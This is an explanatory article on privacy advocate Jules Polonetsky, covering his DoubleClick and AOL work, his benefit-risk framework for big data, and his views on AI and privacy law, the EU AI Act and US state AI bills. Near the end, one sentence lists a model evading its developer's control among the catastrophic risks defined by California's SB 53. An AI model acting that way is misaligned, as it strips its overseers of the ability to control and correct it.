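# Jules Polonetsky's public views on AI, privacy and regulation

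## Polonetsky's career and his case for the benefits of data use

Jules Polonetsky (born 1965) is an American lawyer who has led the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington non-profit that works on data and AI policy, since he co-founded it in 2008. He previously worked at the advertising firm DoubleClick and the internet portal AOL, and before that in New York politics. Much of what he now says about AI goes back to an argument he developed with the privacy lawyer Omer Tene between 2012 and 2014 about "big data", the analysis of very large data sets, often for purposes not foreseen when the data was collected. They argued that this analysis brings society real benefits but also does real harm, so lawmakers should have organizations weigh the two instead of simply restricting how much data they collect.

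### From consumer protection to online advertising

Polonetsky began his career in government, where he worked for Charles Schumer, then a congressman, according to his biography at the Future of Privacy Forum. He represented a southern Brooklyn district in the New York State Assembly from 1994 to 1997 and then ran New York City's Department of Consumer Affairs. In March 2000 DoubleClick hired him as its chief privacy officer, the executive responsible for how the company handled personal data. "I certainly didn't know a great deal about privacy or data protection," he recalls in Carson's *DoubleClick* (2012), a history of the company's privacy team.

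DoubleClick placed banner advertisements on other companies' websites and chose them according to what each visitor had been reading. The advocacy group EPIC (2000), which campaigned against the firm, explained that DoubleClick placed or read a cookie, a small text file holding a unique number, whenever a browser loaded one of its banners, even if the visitor didn't click. The company could read the same number on more than 11,000 sites, which let it combine the visits into a profile. It had about 100 million such profiles, without names.

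In November 1999, DoubleClick bought Abacus Direct, which held records of consumers' names, addresses and catalog purchases. InternetNews.com's *DoubleClick Reworks Privacy Policy* put the Abacus database at about 88 million consumers. DoubleClick planned to combine these records with its own. Partner companies would pass on the names and addresses that customers typed into their sites, so that a cookie number could be linked to a person. Earlier DoubleClick privacy policies had promised anonymity.

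The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wrote to DoubleClick on February 8, 2000, as CNNfn's *FTC probes DoubleClick* (2000) reported. EPIC filed its complaint two days later. On March 2, the chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, said in a statement, "I made a mistake by planning to merge names with anonymous user activity," and promised to wait until government and industry had agreed on privacy standards (Parker, 2000, *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan*). The company appointed Polonetsky within a week. It described his job as a sort of ombudsman for internet users, reporting directly to the board, according to Parker (2000), in *DoubleClick Brings Big Names Aboard to Address Privacy Concerns*. E-Commerce Times criticized the appointment in *DoubleClick Appoints NYC Commish as Window Dressing*.

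Carson slightly overstates the outcome in writing that the FTC eventually ruled that DoubleClick had not violated its privacy policy. In a January 2001 letter, quoted in KDnuggets' *FTC Drops Investigation of DoubleClick* (2001), FTC staff found that the company apparently had not combined Abacus names with browsing records. They added that closing the case was not necessarily a finding of innocence, as InternetNews.com's *FTC Ends DoubleClick Privacy Investigation* (2001) noted. A DoubleClick spokesman told Chief Marketer's *An Urge to Merge* that the company still meant to combine the data and hoped to have a procedure within months. So no authority had decided whether linking the two kinds of record was fair. Polonetsky told Carson that his opinions on privacy had kept changing but always came back to one question: "Are you treating people fairly here?"

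He moved to AOL in 2002. In October 2006 he became its chief privacy officer (Aftab, *Congratulations to AOL on selecting Jules Polonetsky as their new CPO*, 2006). AOL had reorganized its consumer protection work that year in response to its release of users' search data, according to InternetNews.com's *AOL Restructuring Exec Suite Around Privacy* (2006).

In November 2008 he left to start FPF with Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer at Proskauer Rose. *A New Voice in Online Privacy* (Hart, 2008) named AT&T as the sponsor. Polonetsky told MediaPost (*The Future Of The Future of Privacy Forum*, 2008) that he saw an empty middle ground between trade associations and advocacy groups. He wanted to fill it with people from industry who valued personalization but would push companies to do more on privacy than they did on their own.

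FPF has since grown into a global organization that gets much of its money from companies. In *The Future of Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), Polonetsky described its daily work as telling corporate privacy officers, schools and regulators what new laws do and how other countries have handled the same problem. FPF also brokers voluntary codes, and it convened a working group of state lawmakers on AI until February 2025. Polonetsky says that FPF does not lobby and is not an advocacy group, though he acknowledges that it testifies and has "an occasional point of view".

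### How the weighing works

Polonetsky argues that the best uses of large data sets often become clear only after the data has been collected. *Privacy in the Age of Big Data* (2012), which he wrote with Tene, gives the example of the painkiller Vioxx. If the health care group Kaiser Permanente had not linked its clinical and cost records, researchers might never have attributed 27,000 cardiac arrest deaths to the drug. A strict rule of data minimization, under which an organization collects and uses no more personal data than its purpose needs, is hard to reconcile with such discoveries.

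Tene and Polonetsky acknowledged the harms of data use, listing profiling, discrimination, exclusion and loss of control. They also accepted that computer scientists had repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous records back to individuals.

They doubted that individual consent could separate good uses of data from bad ones. People misread privacy policies, and merely feeling in control makes them share more. Few users agree to send browser crash reports, though everyone who uses the browser benefits from them. The essay therefore proposed a "risk matrix" to weigh the value of a use against the risk to the people in the data. Where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, it said, "the legitimacy of processing should be assumed even if individuals decline to consent". The example was website usage statistics, and the essay still called for consent or an opt-out for direct marketing, behavioral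 advertising, data brokers and location-based services.

De-identification, which means removing or altering details so that data is hard to link to a person, was important in keeping the risk side of the matrix low. Tene and Polonetsky opposed treating all data as personal merely because someone might one day re-identify it, since companies would then have no reason to de-identify anything. *Shades of Gray* (Polonetsky, Tene and Finch, 2016) treated de-identification as a spectrum. FPF's summary of that work, *A Visual Guide to Practical Data De-Identification*, calls the techniques "not foolproof" but worth having for the research they allow.

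Although wary of restrictions, Tene and Polonetsky (2013) argued in *Big Data for All* that organizations should have to disclose the criteria they use in automated decisions. They also wrote that the inferences drawn from data are often more worrying than the data itself. They returned to the ethics of algorithmic decisions in *Taming the Golem* (2017), which begins with fears that online platforms had manipulated what American voters saw.

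In September 2014 Polonetsky, Tene and Joseph Jerome turned the idea into a procedure in *Benefit-Risk Analysis for Big Data Projects*. FPF attached the paper to its 2014 submission to the US standards agency, *Public Comments, NIST Privacy Engineering Workshop*. An organization begins with a standard privacy impact assessment, listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would reduce the danger. The three wanted a long list, from tangible harms such as financial loss, through embarrassment and unfair discrimination, to abstract harms such as social stratification and threats to democracy.

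Next the organization gives the project's benefit a raw value, which depends on the nature of the benefit, who receives it and how large it is. It then discounts that value by the chance of success:

discounted benefit = raw value × probability of achieving it

In a made-up example, a benefit worth 100 with a one-in-ten chance counts for 10, while a benefit worth 20 that is almost certain counts for nearly 20. Finally, the organization weighs the discounted benefit against the privacy risk that remains after safeguards. It goes ahead if the benefit is high and the risk is low, and stops if the benefit is low and the risk is high. Mixed cases get a "maybe". The organization may have to repeat the calculation several times, because stronger de-identification lowers the risk but usually lowers the benefit too.

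The paper's worked example is an imaginary fitness app called Road Runner. Its maker keeps records of users' diet, exercise and sleep indefinitely under random identifiers, lets university researchers use them, and encourages employers to give the app to their staff. The chief executive says the data could one day add 40 years to human life. Polonetsky and his co-authors rated the benefit to individual users as highly likely, the benefits to communities and organizations as moderately likely, and the benefit to society as unlikely. Discounting benefits by their likelihood is useful here because it reduces the largest promised benefit the most.

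They left open how much benefit is enough. They wrote that merely asserting that a product will improve is not sufficient, but that requiring proof beyond any doubt is asking too much.

### Ohm's criticism and the question of who decides

Ohm, a law professor who had recently advised the FTC, wrote the sharpest academic reply early on, in *The Underwhelming Benefits of Big Data* (2013). He agreed that data analysis would save lives and said that to oppose it would be to oppose science. But he complained that enthusiasts, including Tene and Polonetsky, counted trivial gains along with important ones.

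Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from search queries, was one of the two health examples in the 2012 essay. As far as Ohm could tell, it had produced some colored maps and an article in *Nature*, and had reportedly overestimated the most recent flu season. Better stock control at Wal-Mart and better recommendations at Amazon were lower on the list. Ohm thought companies could get benefits like these by making a deal with customers up front instead of mining their data over their objections. He wanted analysts to separate public benefit from private gain, and to give more trust to institutions, such as hospitals, that already follow research ethics rules.

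In *Privacy and Big Data*, Tene answered Ohm on a detail. Ohm had played down a study of a harmful interaction between the drugs Paxil and Pravachol because the researchers used search logs only to confirm a hypothesis they had drawn from a database of adverse events. Tene replied that confirmation matters too and that searching the database was itself big data analysis, which seems right. Neither Tene nor Polonetsky defended Flu Trends.

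In their joint reply, *Privacy and Big Data*, Polonetsky and Tene (2013) accepted that society needs criteria for ranking benefits but denied that privacy law could supply them. They argued that experts in fields such as energy conservation and law enforcement should judge how much those benefits are worth. If privacy regulators decided this alone, they would end up regulating all commerce, research and speech. Polonetsky and Tene also made a concession to Ohm on private gain, accepting that when only the company profits, critics may fairly see a transfer of value from the people whose data it exploits.

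The competence argument also applies to companies. If a privacy regulator cannot rank medical research against fraud detection, a company's chief privacy officer is no better placed, and the company stands to gain from the answer. A page of the 2014 paper headed "Who Decides?" suggests internal committees under the chief privacy officer, boards modelled on those that review research on human subjects, outside advisory boards, or some input from regulators. The authors saw that privacy staff could not judge scientific promise by themselves, but their list leaves out the people in the data set.

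The procedure also has a step for identifying who benefits but none for identifying who is harmed. According to Polonetsky and Tene's summary, Jerome warned in 2013 that big data might deepen class disparities, which is the kind of pattern a single total hides. The chance of re-identification is also hard to estimate because it depends on tools and other data sets that do not exist yet.

Another objection is that the harm begins when a company collects data, whatever it does with the data afterwards. The title of a paper by Justin Brookman and G.S. Hans reflects this view: *Why Collection Matters: Surveillance as a De Facto Privacy Harm*. The paper is listed in the table of contents of a volume on big data that FPF and Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society published in January 2014, which Dissent (2014) reproduced in *Articles*, a post on a privacy blog. The 2014 procedure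 can account for this harm because it includes "panoptic surveillance" among its abstract risks, but it provides no way to decide how much weight to give that risk against a cheaper health plan.

### Location records and falls at home

A decade later, Polonetsky was still making his case with examples, but the examples were harder. In his July 2024 interview with Hendrix, he discussed location data. Public health experts use it to learn how disease spreads and which hospitals reach patients from which areas and ethnic backgrounds. The same data can also reveal that someone is gay or has sought reproductive care.

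Under the 2014 procedure, this project's benefit scores well because it is large, public and fairly probable. The risk falls mostly on other people. It may be severe for a woman whose state punishes abortion, but the data set includes few women like her, so adding up benefits and risks across the whole population could lead to approval of a project that she would refuse.

Polonetsky answered that her refusal has to count. If a minority or poor population says it feels at risk because the government might get the data, he told Hendrix, "you can't poo pooh that and say, trust me". This differs in spirit from assuming legitimacy when people decline to consent. But he did not say whether the objection is a veto or one more risk for the organization to enter in the matrix, and his hope of shaping norms "in a nuanced way" fits either. The 2012 essay was firmer on this point, because it promised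 users of location services consent or an opt-out. But an opt-out protects only the person who takes it, and an analyst can still draw conclusions about her neighborhood from everybody else's records.

Anonymizing the records does not solve that problem either. In the interview, Polonetsky rejected the view of some technologists and companies that nobody should object to what they do once they have anonymized the data. He was describing an FPF project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for analyzing data while limiting what the analysis reveals about individuals. A company may learn something about a population and use it against that population without identifying anyone in it. He had made a similar point in his first weeks at FPF, when he told MediaPost, "Anonymous doesn't mean it doesn't matter." This is an important concession from someone whose papers rely so heavily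 on de-identification, because it means that a project can have almost no privacy risk in the ordinary sense and still be unfair.

His other example was an older person living at home. Sensors might predict a fall, which can be devastating for someone in their eighties. To make the prediction, he said, "I need data about where you are in your house", along with much else. Weighing the benefits against the intrusion will often be difficult, even though the person being observed is also the one who gains. Some people with Alzheimer's, whom Polonetsky also had in mind, cannot meaningfully agree, and the relative or care company that installs the sensors has its own interest in cheaper supervision. Polonetsky himself raised the dangers of surveillance and control. He also asked whether developers were training these systems on older people's data at all, since a home assistant that cannot understand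 its user is no help in an emergency. He offered no rule for resolving these problems, but FPF was then talking to foundations about a project to map what companies were doing.

### From self-regulation to legislation

Polonetsky's views on how companies should be regulated have changed considerably. In InternetNews.com's *Q&A* (2008), while still at AOL, he said that self-regulation was "paramount" and that a statute would lock in rules that would soon be out of date. He had helped draft the advertising industry's own code, but he opposed a New York bill based on it because the code was eight years old and had many gaps.

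His best argument was a story about AOL's Buddy List, which showed users when their friends were online. Its inventor told him that a privacy officer would have demanded an opt-in, which would have killed the product, and Polonetsky admitted that he probably would have done so. Even then he accepted that self-regulation could fail, and said legislation was inevitable if business practice and technology did not solve the problem.

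By late 2010 he was asking for more from government. In a letter to the Wall Street Journal that November, which FPF summarized as *We Need an Official To Guard Our Privacy* (2010), he and Wolf called for a senior federal privacy official. The opening lines of their Politico op-ed *Time to double team on Internet privacy* (2010), which the blogger Dissent excerpted on December 2, described the dispute between industry and advocates and declared that the time for "real progress on privacy protections" had come, but did not yet call for a statute. They did not move steadily toward legislation after that, either. Among their op-eds of early 2012, FPF's *News in Review* (2012) lists one on "the legislative option" and another with a headline favoring app developers over regulators.

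In an interview with the Israeli business site CTech, Polonetsky described data protection law as a way of "putting shackles, structure, and purpose" around what companies and governments do with data. The interview, *It is not for Silicon Valley leaders or tech startups to determine*, is undated, but it mentions the fourth anniversary of the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, which took effect in 2018, so the interview dates from 2022.

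AdExchanger's *Sweeping Away The Crumbs And Diving Into What's Truly Important In Privacy*, a podcast summary, is also undated, though its discussion of proliferating state privacy laws suggests the early 2020s or later. The outlet paraphrases Polonetsky as saying that the ship of self-regulation has "long sailed." It also quotes him directly as saying that "the democratic legal process" has to settle questions about how personalization affects people's lives, and that companies and think tanks should not. According to the summary, he still thought the industry could reasonably have argued for self-regulation eight or nine years earlier, so he was describing a change in circumstances more than an error of his own.

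By July 2024 he wanted a national privacy law, he told Hendrix, and regretted the loss of civil rights language from the bill then before Congress. He also partly answered his own 2008 objection, saying that Congress can leave an agency some room to write detailed rules and that the agency can then keep the law up to date as technology changes. The Supreme Court had just ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. He expected that courts would overrule agencies more readily and that Congress would have to write more precise laws, though he thought its staff lacked the technical knowledge to do so.

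## Generative AI, AI safety and the case for building on privacy law

Polonetsky wanted that national privacy law partly because he did not see how Congress could regulate AI without one. He had already discussed the benefits of a comprehensive law on Orrick's *Take 5 for Privacy Podcast* in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release made generative AI a public issue. His fullest account of how AI rules and privacy law fit together is in his July 2024 interview with Hendrix.

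### Existing law first

Polonetsky argued that much of what worries people about AI is familiar. At DoubleClick, the advertisements "kind of optimized themselves" according to who clicked on them, and nobody called it AI. Data protection law had long dealt with discrimination and with scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. More than a dozen US states already had privacy laws. He worried that newcomers would write AI laws without noticing any of this.

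He wanted lawmakers to apply existing laws first, then add rules where those laws fall short or where people have changed their minds. Scraping might be such a case. He said people may have accepted it when it served search engines, but may object now that AI companies could make money from the copied pages while the people who wrote them get nothing.

Polonetsky also uses scraping as an example of why privacy law has to come first. A legislature can't sensibly decide whether a company may train a model on scraped personal data until it has decided whether the company may collect that data and whether it needs consent. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The United States has no such general national rule. If Congress wrote one for AI alone, an AI developer might need permission to copy a page that a data broker could copy freely.

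King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, imagine a fraudster who gets past a bank's security with a customer's voice cloned from a forgotten YouTube video. The fraud is already a crime, but Polonetsky's approach would have lawmakers settle whether the developer of the cloning tool could lawfully train it on people's recordings.

A year earlier, Polonetsky had discussed a case of existing law being applied to generative AI, the Italian data protection authority's decision to block ChatGPT. He was speaking on an undated Red Clover Advisors podcast that mentions events of spring 2023. By then the authority was offering to let OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, restore the service if it explained more about how the system worked and its legal basis for using personal data. Polonetsky thought companies deserved no exemption for building something new: "it's your job to fit in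 the law". But he also compared ChatGPT to Uber, which had broken New York's taxi rules and survived because people wanted the service. He expected regulators to feel the same pressure over AI. This is a weakness in relying on existing law, since popular products may become hard to restrict before anyone has applied it.

Applying the law to a language model is also technically awkward, as Polonetsky showed with his own name. A model stores numbers that capture which words tend to appear together, rather than a file with his biography. From these numbers it wrote a fairly good biography but got his college and law school wrong. He leaned towards treating the model as containing personal information in effect, though he said FPF was still working through the question. If the numbers are personal data, a company may have to correct the law school inside the model, whereas otherwise it might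 only need to filter the output. OpenAI had just responded to a privacy advocate's deletion request, and Polonetsky could no longer look the man up. However, suppressing a name in the output doesn't necessarily remove the person from the model, and Polonetsky expected compliance to take "a lot of technical work".

Polonetsky favored starting with existing law, but he did not think it was enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annual DC Privacy Forum* describes a debate on this question at the group's 2025 Washington conference. A speaker named Rinehart argued that current US law was adaptable and that enforcers needed more resources, not more law. Leah Frazier of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that current law did not address the privacy, security and surveillance risks of amassing training data. The audience began strongly on her side, though Rinehart gained votes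 during the debate. Polonetsky's position in 2024 was closer to Frazier's, because he thought the country lacked rules on collecting data.

Critics of the technology industry also want privacy law to come first. Kak (2023), of the AI Now Institute, told a congressional hearing that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation". She wanted binding data minimization rules that would limit companies' surveillance of their customers and the reuse of data to train AI. Polonetsky argued against strict minimization in the early 2010s, so he and Kak could agree that privacy law should come first and still disagree about most of what it should contain.

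### The debate on data minimization

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) held a debate on this disagreement on June 5, 2024, at the conference where Polonetsky announced its new Center for AI. The motion was that data minimization is compatible with AI development. According to FPF's *AI Forward*, Omer Tene, Polonetsky's co-author on the big data papers, opposed it. He argued that AI works by discovering new trends and correlations, so limiting its data limits its intelligence. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, answered that more data is not always better and that AI development does not require it.

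The final vote was tied at 50% each, and Jain had won over more people than Tene. A few weeks later, Polonetsky told Hendrix that the majority had sided with Tene but that opinion had moved towards Jain. He may have been thinking of the first vote, in which Tene must have been ahead if Jain gained ground and finished level.

Polonetsky described a legitimate conflict of values, in which more data can bring both more accuracy and more risk, and did not say which side he thought was right. Anne Flanagan, who then led the Center for AI, went further in the same interview, suggesting that developers might sometimes be justified in processing somewhat more data, for example to identify children and keep them safe.

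The disagreement is partly about what counts as a purpose, because minimization allows as much data as the purpose needs. The rule excludes very little if "training a general-purpose model" is an acceptable purpose, but many of today's models could not comply if developers had to name something narrower. A national privacy law would have to settle this question, which Polonetsky's argument about the order of legislation does not resolve.

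### The EU AI Act as a warning

Polonetsky cited the EU as an example of what to avoid. For AI systems that use personal data, he had hoped the EU would amend the GDPR, which already has provisions on automated decisions. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who leads FPF's global work, and her team had studied the court cases and regulators' decisions applying those provisions, and lawmakers could have added detail where the provisions fell short. Instead, he told Hendrix, the EU AI Act became "a kind of parallel regulation".

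The Act has many clauses about respecting the GDPR, but Polonetsky thought they left data protection regulators unsure of their role. If a company uses AI to screen job applicants, a data protection authority can ask whether the company had a legal basis for using the applicants' data and whether anyone reviewed the AI's decisions. The authority that enforces the AI Act can examine the data and human oversight of the same system. Some countries have one body that does both jobs and can settle conflicts internally, but others don't. Polonetsky said many data protection regulators saw the Act as a threat that undercut their work. He feared "years and years of court decisions" before anyone understood how the two laws fit together. He compared the result to the layers of regulation on French vineyards, which conflict in ways that are only sometimes logical.

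Flanagan was more forgiving. She pointed out that the AI Act is based on product liability, and that it assumes both a right to data protection and close cooperation between regulators, which has a precedent in telecoms. Her point about products seems important, because an AI component in a machine can injure someone without processing any personal data, and no amendment to the GDPR would have dealt with that. But Polonetsky had asked for amendments only where personal information was involved, so he could accept her point and still object to the overlap.

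Later events support him only in part. In 2025 the loudest complaints about European data protection were about the GDPR itself. *The Draghi Dilemma*, Kuner's guest post for FPF, describes how former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi criticized member states for applying the law inconsistently and called for its "radical simplification". Participants at a European Commission meeting that July, including Kuner, had concluded that it needed no major changes. Because that dispute was about the GDPR's own cost and consistency, it is poor evidence of a conflict between two laws.

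The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, is more relevant. It included a GDPR clause that would let developers rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training AI. The clause is close to what Polonetsky had recommended, and it suggests that the Commission thought the GDPR should deal with AI more directly, but it doesn't show that regulators had been obstructing each other. Amending the GDPR also has risks. Kuner warned before the package appeared that even a small change to one provision may create conflicts with others.

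### Waiting for Congress

In 2023 Polonetsky told Red Clover Advisors that the "best shot" at a privacy law was a promise to regulate AI from Chuck Schumer, his former boss and the Senate majority leader at the time. He reasoned that any serious AI bill would have to include a lot of data protection, and that Schumer knew how to get bills passed.

By the summer of 2024, the bill under discussion was the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). FPF also held a debate on it at its June conference. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution said the law was long overdue and praised its civil rights protections and baseline rules for algorithms. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute worried that its minimization rules would cause problems for AI and doubted that the law would help consumers much. This vote also ended 50% to 50%.

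Polonetsky regretted the loss of APRA's civil rights language, which weakened his argument. He had named discrimination as one of the AI problems that data protection law already handles, and a national law without those provisions would have handled it less well.

The Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies, while the FTC was writing major privacy rules. The ruling made it harder for agencies to act while Congress delayed. Polonetsky told Hendrix he hoped Congress would revive its Office of Technology Assessment and keep experienced staff longer, and he praised Singapore, which pays its senior officials like law firm partners.

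He was patient about the delay, since the GDPR had taken seven years and a US privacy law would regulate much of the economy. He had earlier worried that members and staff had no single text to keep improving, but APRA seemed to give them one, and he said, "We're on our way."

APRA lapsed without a floor vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania is a lead sponsor of its successor, the SECURE Data Act. Garvin (2026), in *FPF's 2026 DC Privacy Forum*, reports that Joyce promoted the bill at FPF's conference on June 10, 2026, emphasizing its consumer protections, concise language and centralized enforcement. Joyce had attended hundreds of meetings about privacy reform over 18 months and was optimistic, but he still said only that the bill "can ultimately be that successful safeguard". Polonetsky opened the conference, but Garvin doesn't report his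 opinion of the bill.

Polonetsky told Hendrix that privacy legislation should take its time and that he could not see how to regulate AI without it. Together, these views imply that national AI rules must wait until Congress agrees on privacy, which by then it had failed to do for many years. He plainly wanted a privacy law soon and did not intend the argument as a case for doing nothing, but a company that wanted no AI rules at all could make the same argument.

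### Advice to companies and officials

Polonetsky told Red Clover that privacy officers used to struggle to persuade business colleagues that a large set of customer data could produce biased results. He said ChatGPT made the problem visible to everyone by being "famously obviously bad as well as incredibly useful", and that this might have been the best way for the world to learn about AI.

He was also concerned about organizations that acquire AI without deciding to, because a supplier adds it to software they already use. Someone there has to ask whether to turn the feature on and what it does with student or employee data. Schools can answer part of this from laws they already follow. Federal rules on student records and children's online privacy restrict services' use of pupils' data for advertising, whether or not the supplier calls its product AI. This is probably the clearest case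 for his approach, because a school principal can apply these rules without waiting for a new law.

Polonetsky had less advice for individuals. He said that he could safely have a public profile because he heads his own organization, but that someone worried about a former spouse or a future employer might need to make their information more private, so people should distrust general advice.

In 2024 he told Axios that the chief AI officers US government agencies were appointing should learn from corporate privacy officers. He said they needed staff, tools and the authority to make others comply. "Otherwise, they can just be for show," he said. E-Commerce Times had said much the same about his own appointment at DoubleClick. He added that the AI Safety Institute, a US government body for developing ways to test AI, could help set standards for agencies but needed proper funding.

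### Extinction, chatbots and agents

Polonetsky has said very little about AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophes. His main remark came in the interview with Hendrix, while he was asking which AI issues were really new. He said that extinction "was not on the radar screen" when people discussed big data, and that now they were discussing it. He continued, "Okay, so maybe," and immediately returned to the importance of building on current law. He neither accepted nor dismissed the danger, and the remark is too brief to show what he thinks about it.

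He came somewhat closer to the subject in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI IMPACT SUMMIT 2026* (2026) lists among his fellow panelists Carina Prunkl, lead writer of that year's International AI Safety Report, and policy staff from Google and xAI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* (2026), he said that competition pushes companies to cut corners when compliance infrastructure is weak or expensive, and that startups and other small firms are particularly at risk. This argument about incentives would apply to privacy as much as to safety. CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026) records that the panel also discussed staged releases and the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it does not attribute these points to particular speakers.

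FPF has been more active than Polonetsky on chatbots and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its June 2026 conference included a debate on young people's use of chatbots. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University argued for restrictions, citing manipulation, isolation and sexual exploitation, and Huddleston replied that age checks would create new privacy problems. Garvin reports that the audience favored more regulation both before and after the debate, but that Huddleston won over more people. Stacey Gray, who leads FPF's AI work, gave a short talk on governing agents. Polonetsky does not necessarily share her views. Two years earlier, he told Hendrix that he and Gray had just been arguing and disagreed, and that this was fine.

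### Is privacy law strong enough?

If lawmakers are to build AI rules on privacy law, that law has to be sound, and the privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks AI is breaking it. His argument in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) bears directly on the plan, though he was not responding to Polonetsky.

Solove starts with the story of the retailer Target, which used purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant. Shoppers who knew they were telling Target what they bought did not know they were also revealing a medical fact. AI makes such inferences easier and less predictable. Solove cites research that inferred people's political party from their Facebook likes with 85% accuracy, and a review of 327 studies that inferred traits including income, health, religion and sexual orientation.

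Most privacy laws rely on telling people what data a company collects and letting them agree or opt out. He concludes that this choice becomes "a farce" if the company can infer facts people never agreed to share. Many laws also give extra protection to sensitive data such as health records. He concludes that if a shopping list reveals a pregnancy, either the list and nearly all other data are sensitive too, or the company can get around the protection by inferring what it may not ask.

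Polonetsky would probably accept much of this. He and Tene had made similar points about consent and inferences in their big data papers, and their weighing of benefits against risks can take inferences into account. But in 2024 he recommended that lawmakers build on current law, which in the United States relies heavily on notices, opt-outs and lists of sensitive data. If Solove is right, Congress should change that approach before adding AI rules, instead of copying the state laws into a national statute. That would be a larger and presumably slower job.

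AI agents strain privacy law in a different way. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, agree with Polonetsky that AI is not exempt from ordinary privacy principles, and they find that regulators increasingly share this view. But they point out that an agent may itself decide what data it needs, take more than the task requires and move it between contexts before the user understands what has happened. This makes it hard for a company to describe in advance how its software will use data. Nyitray, in *Privacy governance was not built for agents*, calls traditional privacy governance inadequate for such systems. Hahn and Alva are more hopeful, and want developers to build the limits into the software.

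Other dangers involve no personal data. FPF's *California's SB 53* sets out the catastrophic risks defined in the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. They include expert-level help with making a biological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and a model that evades its developer's control. Inspecting every record a company holds about people would not show a privacy regulator whether the company's model can help someone make a pathogen.

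Polonetsky's method allows for new rules where existing law is inadequate, and his "maybe" about extinction suggests he knew it might be. But his argument about timing doesn't apply to these risks. Whether a company may scrape personal data doesn't affect whether it should test its model for weapons knowledge, so lawmakers have no reason to delay testing rules until Congress passes a privacy law.

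## State AI laws and the dispute over FPF's working group

In the summer of 2023, without waiting for Congress, legislators from nearly thirty states began meeting to learn about AI and coordinate their bills. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, led the group, and FPF organized it. By early 2025 free-market writers were accusing FPF of bringing European regulation to America, and Polonetsky ended FPF's involvement. His statement announcing this is his fullest account of his views on state AI laws.

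### How the group worked

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group met seven times in its first round, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had more than 200 members from over 45 states by October 2024. A steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency chose the topics.

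FPF helped the committee find speakers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff, and no one could repeat participants' remarks elsewhere. FPF's corporate members took part only if the committee invited them as experts.

Officially, the group had no bill of its own. FPF said the group's purpose was shared understanding, but that members might file bills or publish model legislation on their own initiative. This distinction was less clear by December 2024, when the group published an open letter through IAPP, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. The group wrote that its members were "working together on legislation for 2025" and planned to release draft models by early January.

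### The Colorado AI Act

After the first round of meetings, Maroney and Colorado Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez coordinated their drafting. Byte Back reports that Rodriguez's bill largely followed Maroney's. Connecticut's bill failed after the governor threatened a veto, but Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed his state's version on May 17, 2024. At the time, FPF's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* described the act as "informed by" consultations that included the working group.

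The Colorado AI Act covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Companies that built these systems and companies that used them, known as deployers, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

If a large employer bought software to rank job applicants, for example, the developer had to tell the employer what kind of data the software was trained on, how it was tested for bias and what its known limitations were. The employer had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact every year and tell applicants that it was using AI. Rejected applicants could appeal, to a human where technically feasible. If a company did all this, courts would presume that it had taken reasonable care. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

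### Objections from free-market and consumer groups

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted similar bills in about a dozen states by March 2025. He called them "copycat bills" and blamed the working group. He objected mainly that the bills regulated companies before anyone had proved any harm. He argued that civil rights and consumer protection laws already applied to discrimination by AI systems, and that the new paperwork would fall hardest on small firms without compliance departments. He cited an estimate by Chamber of Progress, an industry group, that Virginia's bill would cost AI developers nearly $30 million.

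This is close to Polonetsky's own advice to apply existing laws first, but those laws may not be enough. A rejected applicant can already sue for discrimination, but she first has to learn that software played a part in the decision, and the Colorado act would have required that disclosure. Thierer also exaggerated when he wrote that under such bills "state bureaucrats must determine which AI innovations are allowed to go to market". Colorado required documents and assessments, but no official had to approve a product before its sale.

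The policy writer Dean Ball made the most detailed comparison with European law in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025). He pointed out that both the EU AI Act and the state bills single out high-stakes decisions and require impact assessments. Virginia's bill exempted four kinds of system, including those meant to "perform a narrow procedural task", and the EU act has the same four exemptions in almost the same words.

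Ball borrowed an estimate, made for the EU act before ChatGPT existed, that compliance would typically add 5–15% to what a company spends on AI. This is only a rough guide to the cost of US state laws. He accepted that some algorithmic discrimination was real, citing hospital software that recommended less care for black patients because it had learned from past spending. But he thought existing law could deal with such cases after they happened.

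Ball named FPF as the proximate cause of the bills. He argued that much of what FPF does is help with "the export of European technology regulation" to state legislatures. Nearly every lawmaker on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, often with identical wording, and FPF staff had written broadly supportive articles. Ball conceded that nobody could say who had led the drafting, but he found it hard to believe that FPF had been entirely neutral.

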